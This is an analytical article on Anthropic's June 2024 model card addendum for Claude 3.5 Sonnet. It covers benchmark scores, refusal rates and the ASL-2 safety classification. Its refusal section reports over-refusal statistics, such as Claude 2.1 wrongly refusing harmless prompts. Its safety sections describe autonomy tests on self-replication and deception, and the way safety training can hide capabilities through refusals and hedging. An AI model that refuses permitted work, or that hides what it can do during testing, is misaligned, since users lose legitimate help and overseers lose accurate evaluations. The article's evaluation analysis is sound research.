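# Anthropic's June 2024 model card addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet: what it reported, concluded and left out

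## What the addendum is and how it extended the Claude 3 model card

On 20 June 2024 the AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model that takes in text and images and writes text. The company also published the eight-page *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a supplement to its much longer March 2024 report on the Claude 3 models. The addendum's first main claim is that the new model outperforms Claude 3 Opus, until then Anthropic's most capable model. Its second is that the new model stays at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a tier of Anthropic's own risk scale for models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. About five pages of benchmark scores and human ratings support the first claim, and roughly one page of prose supports the second.

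Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after OpenAI's GPT-4o. Goldman (2024), in *Anthropic’s rivalry with OpenAI heats up*, took the timing as a sign of how hard the top companies were competing. One copy of the launch post is dated 21 June, but the update log on the Claude 3 card and a notice from Amazon's cloud business, *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model now available in Amazon Bedrock* (AWS, 2024), both give 20 June. The API name that software uses to call the model also contains that date: claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620. Anthropic added the name to its code library the same day, in the GitHub change *feat(api): add new claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 model* (2024). In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded model under the same product name, so this report calls the original the June model.

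### A mid-tier model that overtook the top tier

Anthropic sold the Claude 3 models in three sizes. Opus was the largest, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. Customers paid per token, which is a word or part of a word. According to Simon Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, a million input tokens cost $15 with Opus, $3 with Sonnet and $0.25 with Haiku at launch, and a million output tokens cost $75, $15 and $1.25 respectively. Engadget's *Anthropic’s newest Claude chatbot beats OpenAI’s GPT-4o in some benchmarks* describes Haiku as the fastest model in each generation, Opus as the most powerful, and Sonnet as a balance between the two.

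The June model broke that order. In its launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), Anthropic priced the model at $3 for input and $15 for output, the same as the older Sonnet and a fifth of the price of Opus. Anthropic said it ran twice as fast as Opus and had a context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) of 200,000 tokens. The model was also available on the free Claude.ai service. Willison, in a launch-day post also titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, thought it was probably the best model then available, and noted that GPT-4o cost more for input, at $5, and the same for output.

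Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus later in 2024. In the meantime, its most capable model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cheaper middle model, rather than an Opus model. This also affects the safety claim, because Anthropic's testing rules depended partly on how much computation went into a model and on which model was the most capable.

### The card that the addendum extended

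Researchers devised the model card for simpler systems than Claude. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record, so that people could judge whether the model suited their purpose. They suggested nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people or conditions for which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Their two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that classifies toxic comments. Under model details, they asked for the version and how it differs from earlier ones, partly so that users could match known bugs to the right version. They did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

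The original model card format, written for models such as smile detectors, is a poor fit for general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reporting of test results, points out that the format covers ethical considerations but has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. Developers of large language models had to add that structure themselves. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the card for Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, is 42 pages long including references and has a separate section on catastrophic risk.

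| Section of the Claude 3 card | Pages | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 1–2 | The three models, the hardware and software used in training, a knowledge cutoff of August 2023 |
| 2. Model details | 2–3 | Intended, unintended and prohibited uses; safeguards against misuse; training data and process; release decisions |
| 3. Security | 4 | Access controls, monitoring and penetration testing |
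| 4. Social responsibility | 4 | Constitutional AI (training a model against a written set of principles), data workers, carbon offsets |
| 5. Core capabilities evaluations | 4–23 | Benchmarks, standardized exams, vision, refusals, human preferences, languages, factual accuracy, long documents |
| 6. Catastrophic risk evaluations and mitigations | 23–26 | Tests of autonomous replication, biology and cyber skills; the ASL-2 classification |
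| 7. Trust and safety, societal impact | 26–31 | Adversarial tests with images, elections, discrimination and bias |
| 8. Areas for improvement | 31–32 | Known faults, such as invented facts and weaker performance in low-resource languages |
| 9. Appendix | 32–38 | Example conversations, further benchmark results, prompting method |

Capabilities take up about half of the Claude 3 model card and most of the addendum. The card's section on catastrophic risk is shorter, but it includes named tasks, thresholds and some results.

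### Why an addendum, and how Anthropic published it

Anthropic explained in one sentence why it didn't write a new card: the June model is "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". On the same day, it presented the model to customers as the first release of a forthcoming Claude 3.5 family. Both descriptions can be true, since a new family can evolve from an old one, but the first model in a new family would seem to call for more documentation than an update to an existing one.

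The choice mattered because Anthropic (2023) had promised to publish model cards for "significant new models", covering capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended use cases. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which also defines the safety levels, but did not define what makes a model significant or new. The addendum covers capabilities and evaluations but relies on the older card for the model's limitations and intended uses, so Anthropic kept the promise in full only if the two documents count as one.

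Anthropic published the addendum as a separate file and also attached it to the end of the Claude 3 model card, after page 42, with a dated note on the card's front page. The text is the same in both places, except that the attached copy has 29 references and the separate file has 28. The extra reference is a link to the website of the UK's AI Safety Institute. On the same day, Anthropic corrected the colours in one of the card's charts and noted the change beneath it. It did not update the March text to reflect the new model, so the abstract still calls Opus Anthropic's "most capable offering", although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had surpassed it. A second addendum, dated 22 October 2024, was added to the same file, which now covers six models.

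The June addendum has three parts. The introduction is one paragraph. The evaluations section contains all five tables and three figures. The tables give scores for reasoning and knowledge, vision, coding, refusals, and the retrieval of facts from long texts. Two of the figures plot results from that retrieval test, and the third shows how often human raters preferred each model. The safety section fills page 6, and references take up the last two pages. In places the addendum is hard to use without the Claude 3 model card. For example, a footnote refers readers to Section 5.5 of the card for the calculation behind the human ratings.

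Anthropic did not list which statements in the card still applied, so readers have to work this out topic by topic, with mixed success. The security measures and the acceptable use policy very probably carried over, since they belong to the company more than to any one model. The training approach seems to have carried over in outline, since Anthropic refers in the addendum to the same aim of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic's statements on user data are similar but not identical. In the card, it said it had trained the Claude 3 models on no data submitted by users or customers. In the launch post, it said its general rule was not to train on such data without a user's explicit permission.

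The training data date in the March card does not apply to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though a reader of the June addendum could have assumed it did. The card gives August 2023 for the Claude 3 models, and the June addendum doesn't indicate a different date. In the October addendum, attached to the same file, Anthropic put the June model's knowledge cutoff at April 2024, eight months later.

Anthropic later moved away from addenda. Its developer documentation listed Anthropic's *Claude 3 model card*, "with an addendum for 3.5", beside a separate system card for Claude 3.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade within the Sonnet line, is also a full document and includes RSP evaluations, although the company did not consider that model an advance on its most capable ones.

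### The policy behind the ASL-2 claim

Version 1.0 of the RSP took effect on 19 September 2023 and was still in force in June 2024. In it, Anthropic committed to match its safeguards to the dangers of its models, and to pause training or delay release if the safeguards fell behind. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, defined as large-scale devastation, on the order of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It did not cover misinformation, bias or toxic output.

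Anthropic loosely modeled the AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a description of capabilities with two sets of measures, one for storing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and one for letting people use it. The lowest level, ASL-1, is for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk. In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a program that only plays chess.

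ASL-2 is for models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe but show early signs of the capabilities needed to cause one. Such a model might give information about weapons that adds little to what a search engine offers, or that is hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to be of much use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its leading model of 2023, in this class. In the addendum, Anthropic defines ASL-2 as meaning that the model "does not pose risk of catastrophic harm" and leaves out the early signs, so a reader without the policy at hand could find the label more reassuring than it should be.

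A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early ability to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined the second condition as a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks. A model also qualifies if it could meet either condition after further work costing less than 1% of its original training. That work includes elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or extra training to draw out a model's full ability. Refusing dangerous requests therefore does not lower a model's level, since someone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away within that budget.

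If the model had reached ASL-3, Anthropic would have had to secure its weights so well that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them, and that even states could do so only at significant expense. It also could not have released the model until outside experts had tried and failed to get seriously useful help from it towards causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic also set two separate triggers for testing for the next level. The first was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which Anthropic defined as roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique. This is about *C* × *g*, where *C* is the computation actually spent and *g* is the factor by which better methods have reduced the computation needed for the same result. A run with twice the computation of the last tested model, and methods twice as efficient, would count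 as a fourfold rise. In practice *g* is hard to observe, so Anthropic planned to track the scaling of capabilities instead, for example through cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

The fourfold interval between rounds of testing was paired with a safety margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning, and aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the warning line and the level of real concern. If a model just missed the warning line in one round, it could be trained to four times its effective compute before the next round and still be below the level of concern, if the estimate was right.

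Under the second trigger, Anthropic was to test again every three months, regardless of any change in effective compute, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), tools and similar improvements. The definition of effective compute already includes better fine-tuning, but a measure such as cross-entropy loss could easily fail to reflect it, which is probably why the policy also set a fixed interval. A month before the addendum, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restated both rules as current practice: Anthropic tested models before release if they had four times the compute of the most recently tested one, and tested its most capable model again every three months.

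Claude 3.5 Sonnet became Anthropic's most capable model on 20 June. Anthropic reports in the addendum that the model fell short of the fourfold threshold, but does not mention the three-month rule.

The policy was less strict about publishing results than about testing. Anthropic promised to share evaluation results after a model's release "where possible", sometimes in the first model card and sometimes later if a delay served a broad safety interest. It set no minimum for how much detail it would publish.

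## Scores published against Claude 3 Opus: benchmarks, coding, refusals and human ratings

Most of the capability scores in the addendum come from public tests that outsiders can run to compare results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on all eight text and coding benchmarks and all five vision benchmarks that Anthropic reported. It did less well against GPT-4o, and some of its leads are too small to mean much.

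### Benchmark scores

The table shows a selection of the benchmarks, plus a test of retrieval from long texts. All scores are percentages.

| Test | What it measures | June model | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.4 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| MMLU, five-shot | Undergraduate-level knowledge | 88.7 | 86.8 | not given |
| MMLU, zero-shot | The same | 88.3 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
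| MATH | Mathematical problem solving | 71.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in Python | 92.0 | 84.9 | 90.2 |
| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics in many languages | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| MMMU | Questions about images in academic subjects | 68.3 | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 67.7 | 50.5 | 63.8 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts and graphs | 90.8 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
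| Recall at 200,000 tokens | Finding one sentence in a long text | 99.7 | 98.3 | not given |

A five-shot test gives the model five worked examples before the question, and a zero-shot test gives it none. For most of these scores, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain of thought.

GPQA Diamond was the hardest of the science and knowledge tests. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and random guessing would score 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the questions were selected from a larger set of 448 because two experts both answered them correctly and most skilled non-experts got them wrong, even with web access. Anthropic also tried majority voting, in which the model answers each question 32 times and the most common answer counts. With this method and five worked examples,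 Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2% and Opus 59.5%. Experts scored 65% on the full set, but that is a poor comparison for the Diamond scores because Diamond includes only questions that both experts answered correctly.

The recall test is much easier. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic describes hiding a target sentence in a collection of documents and asking a question that only this sentence answered. It used 30 sentence-and-question pairs and two kinds of background text, and varied the length of the collection and the position of the sentence. It also added a line to the prompt that primed the model to quote the most relevant sentence, because this reduced refusals. Opus already scored above 98%, so the test could show little improvement. Finding one planted sentence also doesn't show that a model can reason over a whole long document.

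### The comparison with GPT-4o

Besides claiming a win over Opus, Anthropic wrote in the addendum that the June model "sets new performance standards" on GPQA, MMLU and HumanEval, and made much the same claim in the launch post. GPT-4o has scores on eleven of the thirteen benchmarks. The June model led on eight of them and trailed on MATH, MMMU and zero-shot MMLU. Of those three, Anthropic claimed a record only on MMLU, so only that claim is in doubt.

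Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best MMLU score was 90.4%, with five examples and chain of thought, but Anthropic listed no competitor's score for that setting. With five examples and no chain of thought, it beat Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and an April checkpoint of Meta's Llama 3 400B, but Anthropic listed no score for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.4 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the only setting with scores for both.

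That deficit also depends on which GPT-4o score is used. Anthropic took GPT-4o's scores from OpenAI's own publications, but OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, lists somewhat different scores for the same May 2024 version of the model. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", GPT-4o scored 87.2% on MMLU, which would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead. It scored 49.9% instead of 53.6% on GPQA, 91.0% instead of 90.2% on HumanEval, and the same on MATH. OpenAI warns that such tests are sensitive to prompting. The two models were about level on MMLU, and neither clearly set a new standard.

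Independent tests by the research group Epoch AI rank the models in the same order as the published GPQA Diamond scores. Epoch AI lists 54% for the June model, 49% for GPT-4o and 47% for Opus, all lower than published, perhaps because of different prompts and settings. Epoch AI later compared one model from each of eight developers and found that self-reported GPQA Diamond scores were within three points of its own measurements. The June model, which was not in that comparison, has a larger gap of about five points. On the hardest problems in MATH, Epoch AI lists the June model at 52% and GPT-4o at 51%, so GPT-4o's lead on the full test did not extend to them.

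### How much could be chance

Anthropic gave no error bars for these scores, but readers can estimate them using a method that Evan Miller of Anthropic set out five months later. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The true score on the whole pool should then lie within about two standard errors of the measured score in 95% of cases.

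*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record score of 92.0% is about 151 correct solutions, three more than GPT-4o's 90.2%. The difference of 1.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about three points, so the scores can't show which model was better at such tasks.

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which gives the June model's score a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors in the two models' scores were independent, the 95% interval for its nine-point lead over Opus would run from about −1 to 19 points, which does not quite rule out a tie. That interval is probably too wide, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models'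 results, a value he uses in an example, the interval narrows to about 2 to 16 points. Outsiders can't calculate the exact interval because Anthropic did not publish the models' answers to individual questions.

In the March model card, Anthropic said that GPQA scores varied a lot from run to run, so it averaged ten runs for Opus and shuffled the order of the answer options each time. It did not say in the addendum whether it had done the same for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

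Larger tests give more precise scores. Miller counts 5,000 questions in MATH, which would make the standard error about 0.6 points. The June model's 11-point lead over Opus is therefore well beyond what chance would produce, and so is its 5.5-point deficit to GPT-4o, if both companies used the full set. MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in another. Allowing for this, Miller found a standard error of 1.6 points on data from Anthropic models, which is larger than the June model's 0.9-point lead over Opus.

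The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus overall is stronger than the evidence for some of its leads on individual tests. If the two models were equally good and the thirteen tests were independent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would win all of them about once in 8,000 tries. The real odds are less extreme because the tests overlap in what they measure and Anthropic chose them, but chance is still a poor explanation for all thirteen wins.

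### The agentic coding test

HumanEval asks for short, self-contained pieces of code. Anthropic also ran an internal test that is closer to a programmer's daily work, and used a similar one to measure autonomy in its safety tests. The problems came from real pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Each problem went through the same steps:

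1. The model received an open-source codebase and a description in plain language of the desired change.
2. It searched, read and edited the files, typically three or four and at most twenty.
3. It could write and run code, look at the outcome and correct its own mistakes as it went along. All this took place in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access.
4. Once the model had submitted its solution, Anthropic ran the project's tests, including tests of the new feature or fix. The model never saw these tests, and a solution counted only if it passed all of them.

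The June model solved 64% of the problems, Opus 38%, Claude 3 Sonnet 21% and Claude 3 Haiku 17%. This is the most striking result in the addendum, but also one of the hardest to check, because Anthropic did not publish the problems or say how many there were. The margin of error on the 26-point lead over Opus would be about 19 points with 50 problems and about 6 with 500. The lead would be statistically significant with as few as 27 problems, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

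Anthropic also did not say whether the pull requests were newer than the model's training data. The sandbox kept the model from looking up the original fixes online, but the model may have seen some of them during training. Passing every test doesn't prove that code is well written or easy to maintain. The June results cover only Claude models, so they don't show how the June model compared with GPT-4o.

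Later results make the lead over Opus more believable. Anthropic's October 2024 *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded model (the October addendum) included scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that also asks models to resolve real issues in open-source projects and grades them with hidden tests. The June model solved 33.4% of the problems and Opus 22.2%. This lead was smaller in percentage points than the one on the internal test, but the June model still solved about 1.5 times as many problems as Opus, compared with 1.7 times on the internal test. Anthropic also ran the internal test on its two new models, which solved 78% and 74%, and again did not give the number of problems. The five models with scores on both tests ranked in the same order on each.

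Models have since scored close to the maximum on two of these tests. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to R&D World (2026).

### Refusals

A chatbot can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Anthropic tested for both with two public datasets, WildChat and XSTest.

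| Model | Toxic WildChat prompts rightly refused (high is good) | Non-toxic WildChat prompts wrongly refused (low is good) | Safe XSTest prompts wrongly refused (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June model | 96.4% | 11.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.6% | 8.8% | 36.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 90.0% | 6.6% | 33.1% |

WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe offering people free access in return for permission to collect their chats. The full dataset has about a million conversations, and Anthropic cited an earlier release with 570,000. The researchers used two automatic classifiers to find toxic messages. At least one classifier flagged 10.5% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.7%. The researchers then checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that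 most were toxic.

Anthropic did not say how it drew its toxic and non-toxic samples from WildChat. Of the user messages in WildChat that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5% were sexual. If Anthropic's toxic sample had a similar mix, the 96.4% score mostly reflects how the model handled sexual requests, and is weak evidence of how it handled requests for help with weapons or hacking. Each classifier also misses messages that the other catches, so the non-toxic sample may have included some toxic prompts, and some of the refusals counted in the 11.0% may have been correct.

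*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, with 25 in each of ten types. Examples include where to buy a can of coke, how to gut a fish and how to build a weapon in Minecraft. In the March card, Anthropic puts the number of harmless prompts at about 200, so it may have used only part of the set. The June model's 1.7% would be about 3 wrong refusals out of 200 prompts or 4 out of 250, and Opus's 8.3% would be about 17 or 21. Either way, chance would not easily explain the difference.

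XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Anthropic reported results only for the safe prompts and used the toxic WildChat prompts to test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

Anthropic said the June model had fewer wrong refusals and more correct ones than Opus, which is true on all three measures. On ordinary WildChat prompts, however, the improvement was less than one point, and the June model wrongly refused more often than both smaller Claude 3 models. A customer who switched to the June model from Claude 3 Sonnet, which cost the same, would have seen far fewer refusals of prompts that only sounded dangerous, but possibly slightly more refusals of everyday ones.

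The upgraded model's results show how hard it is to reduce wrong refusals while still refusing toxic prompts. Anthropic reported in October that the model wrongly refused 5.3% of non-toxic WildChat prompts, less than half the June model's rate. But it correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic ones, down from 96.4%, and its wrong refusals on XSTest rose to 4.3%.

All these rates depend on what counts as a refusal. According to the March card, Anthropic had another model grade the answers and searched them for typical refusal phrases. Röttger and colleagues graded their answers by hand because refusals take many forms. They also had a separate category for partial refusals, such as an answer that first objects and then helps. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, 21.6% of answers to safe prompts were partial refusals and another 38% were full refusals. Anthropic did not explain how it had treated partial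 refusals.

### Human ratings

Anthropic also asked people to chat with its models and rate them. According to the March card, raters saw two answers at each turn and picked the better one, following instructions for the task. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won against a baseline, here Opus. A win rate of 50% means raters had no overall preference.

Win rates can also be converted into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. Under the formula Anthropic used in the March card, a win rate *R* means a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*R*/(1 − *R*)) points, so 64% is worth about 100 points. The last column of the table comes from the October addendum, which compared Opus with the June model again, this time with the June model as the baseline. Subtracting Opus's win rate from 100 gives a second estimate of the June model's win rate.

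| Task | June model's win rate against Opus | Lead in Elo points | Estimate from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 82% | 263 | – |
| Finance | 73% | 173 | – |
| Philosophy | 73% | 173 | – |
| Medicine | 68% | 131 | – |
| Documents | 66% | 115 | 58% |
| Honesty | 66% | 115 | 58% |
| Creative writing | 62% | 85 | 59% |
| Following instructions about images | 61% | 78 | 66% |
| Coding | 60% | 70 | 61% |
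| Science and engineering | 58% | 56 | – |
| Following instructions | 56% | 42 | 54% |
| Languages other than English | 55% | 35 | 56% |
| Harmlessness | 52% | 14 | 53% |

Raters preferred the June model on every task, and in October it stayed ahead on all eight tasks that Anthropic measured again. Some of its leads changed a good deal. For example, its win rate for honesty fell from 66% to 58%, which cut its lead from 115 to 56 Elo points. Neither document gives the number of raters or comparisons. The text of the June addendum quotes the win rates for law, finance and philosophy, the three highest of the five expert fields, while those for medicine and for science and engineering appear only in the chart.

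Human ratings can capture qualities that benchmarks miss, such as whether an answer is clear and useful. Anthropic acknowledged in the March card that the ratings are noisy and that the situations crowdworkers invent don't fully represent real use. Even an expert's preference for one legal answer over another doesn't prove that the preferred answer is correct.

The ratings for honesty and harmlessness came from adversarial conversations, in which crowdworkers tried to get the model to say something false or harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 52% on harmlessness is barely better than a tie. Distinguishing it from 50% with 95% confidence would take about 2,400 independent comparisons. Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, scored 55% on harmlessness but only 42% on honesty. Its higher harmlessness score may partly reflect excessive caution. Raters on the harmlessness test chose the less harmful answer, so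 refusing usually helped a model win, and in Anthropic's March tests Claude 2.1 wrongly refused 35.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

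## The dangerous-capability tests and the ASL-2 conclusion

In the safety section of the addendum, Anthropic explains why it tested the June model for dangerous capabilities, describes the kinds of tests it ran, and concludes that the model is ASL-2, but it gives no test scores.

### Whether the policy required the tests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with less than four times the effective compute of Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic judged that its RSP did not require it to repeat the full test protocol. Anthropic did not say how large the increase was or how it had measured it.

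Anthropic tested the model anyway. It called regular testing before a release important "even if not formally required by our RSP", because it was still learning how to design such tests and how often to run them. It also cited three sets of voluntary commitments to do targeted testing before any major release: its 2023 commitments to the White House, the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024.

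The RSP's rule on testing every three months casts some doubt on the phrase "not formally required". Anthropic applied the rule to "its models" in general. It released Opus on 4 March 2024, so if it had finished testing Opus by then, the next round was due by about 4 June, 16 days before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule does not distinguish between a full protocol for compute jumps and a lighter one for quarterly rounds.

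Anthropic's statement could still be accurate. It refers to testing before a release, and the RSP tied these tests to compute and elapsed time, not release dates. Anthropic may also have tested Opus again separately. In May, Anthropic had restated the rule as applying to its most capable model, and Opus was the most capable one released before 20 June.

In May 2024, before the June release, a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* asked whether the three-month condition applied during training or only afterwards. Anthropic also called the definition of the interval ambiguous in October 2024, when it disclosed that one round of tests had finished three days late, without naming the model. This doesn't establish that Anthropic broke the rule in June. The tests on the June model may well have also served as the quarterly round, but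 in that case the policy did require them.

### The tests, the thresholds and the council

Anthropic tested the June model in three areas:

- **CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks.** Automated tests measured the model's knowledge. Anthropic also measured how much the model improved the performance of non-experts on related tasks.
- **Cybersecurity.** The model attempted capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tested whether it could find security flaws and write code to exploit them.
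- **Autonomy.** The model wrote code that had to pass tests fixed in advance, much as in the agentic coding test.

Before testing, Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" for each area. It chose cautious thresholds, intending that a model would cross one before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic planned to convene a council if the June model crossed one, made up of its Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy), the leaders of the evaluations and outside experts. The council would have decided whether the model was close enough to ASL-3 to need more intensive tests or stronger protections.

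This plan was looser than the response the RSP required. Under the RSP, Anthropic had committed to pause training and analyse the risk if a model crossed an evaluation threshold, unless the company already had the security measures for the next level. In the addendum, Anthropic did not mention a pause or say whether the RSP's response rules applied to this round of tests.

Anthropic reported the results in three sentences. It said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk-relevant abilities had increased compared with Claude 3 Opus, and that the increases were consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had used. No score exceeded a safety threshold, so Anthropic classified the model as ASL-2.

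### How Anthropic allowed for refusals

Anthropic trains its released models to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal counts as a failed answer even if the model could have answered correctly, so test results can understate what the model can do. In the RSP, Anthropic had committed to making a proper effort to avoid this error.

In a human trial of Opus, Anthropic compared people who answered harmful biology questions with the model's help to people who had only internet search. Those who used Opus without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time. Those who used it with safeguards showed no change in either, so a trial of the safeguarded version alone would have missed the effect.

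Anthropic accounted for the June model's refusals in two ways. It measured how often the model refused on different topics, and found that refusals made it substantially less useful for clearly harmful requests. These results are evidence about the safety of the released product, but they don't affect the safety level, which depends on the model's underlying ability. Anthropic also used unspecified "internal research techniques" to get answers without refusals, and used those answers to estimate how a helpful-only model (one trained to help but not to refuse) would have scored.

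Anthropic warned that this estimate could be too low, because safety training may also lead a model to hedge. Testers can count refusals and try to get around them. A vague or incomplete answer is harder to deal with, because it looks the same as one from a model that lacks the knowledge. For Opus, Anthropic had used a version that refused less, but it did not say whether it had one for the June model.

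### What Anthropic had disclosed about Opus

The Claude 3 card gives a much clearer view of how close Opus came to its warning lines.

| Area | Warning line for Opus | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Passing at least half of five tasks, with a success rate of at least 10% on each | Failed at least three of the five, with some partial progress |
| Biology, human trial | People below expert level become more than 25% more accurate with the model than with Google alone | A "minor uplift" without safeguards |
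| Biology, automated tests | A 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on either of two question sets | Below the line, with mixed results |
| Cybersecurity | Success at least one time in five in at least two of six classes of expert task, and expert reviewers see researcher-level intuition in the transcripts | 30% on one task, with substantial hints |

In the autonomy tests, the model tried to complete tasks without human help, such as hacking into a service or altering another language model. Anthropic aimed for tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A single success in ten attempts counted as a pass, because Anthropic expected it could easily improve a model that succeeded that often. This was a low threshold, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would pass about 65% of the time (its chance of failing all ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%).

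Anthropic described Opus as "clearly below" the autonomy line, but the published count is less decisive. The line was half of five tasks, which means three in practice. Opus failed at least three, so it could have passed as many as two, one short of the line. Anthropic's description of the failures is better evidence. It said Opus gave up too easily, invented facts, could not fix its own errors and made simple mistakes, and that even its partial successes were unreliable.

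The 30% score in cybersecurity was above the 20% rate, but the threshold also required success in two classes of task. Anthropic's advisers read the transcripts and were not concerned. Opus had needed substantial hints, and the test assumed that an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the cyber tests without hints, though with detailed ones it could often write an attack script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic acknowledged that better prompting and fine-tuning might solve some of the failures.

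Opus beat the older Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice biology test but did worse on some experimental tests of biological design. Anthropic took this as a sign that the biology tests, too, had not brought out the model's full ability.

Anthropic's teams roughly estimated the effect of better elicitation in a longer report on the Opus tests, published in May 2024. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, they thought three more months of elicitation work, with no further pretraining, would give Opus a 30% chance of crossing the autonomy threshold, a 30% chance of crossing at least one CBRN threshold, and a 5% chance for cybersecurity. An Anthropic employee who had contributed to the estimates cautioned in the discussion that people might be placing too much confidence in the 30% figure, partly because it was uncertain which thresholds the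 next round would use.

Anthropic released the June model three and a half months after Opus, with greater abilities and newer elicitation techniques. If the estimates were roughly right, such a model had a real chance of crossing one of the thresholds set for Opus. But Anthropic designed new tests for the June round and did not say whether the June model would have crossed the old thresholds. The model's staying below the new thresholds doesn't show that it would have stayed below the old ones.

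### From replication tasks to software engineering

The biggest known change was in the autonomy tests. For Opus, Anthropic chose tasks that would indicate progress towards gaining resources, exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it tested whether the model could write code as well as a software engineer.

The RSP allowed for this change. The autonomy condition for ASL-3 referred to five listed tasks, but Anthropic called them placeholders that would "almost certainly change substantially". In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an October 2024 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter concluded that the condition applied to tasks of this type and difficulty, not just to those five. One of the five, adding a feature to an open-source web framework, was already close to ordinary software engineering.

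Testers can take software problems from real projects and grade them automatically, and a larger set gives a more precise score than five tasks can. A model would probably need to write and debug code to copy itself and keep running, so a low score on these problems would be good evidence against dangerous autonomy.

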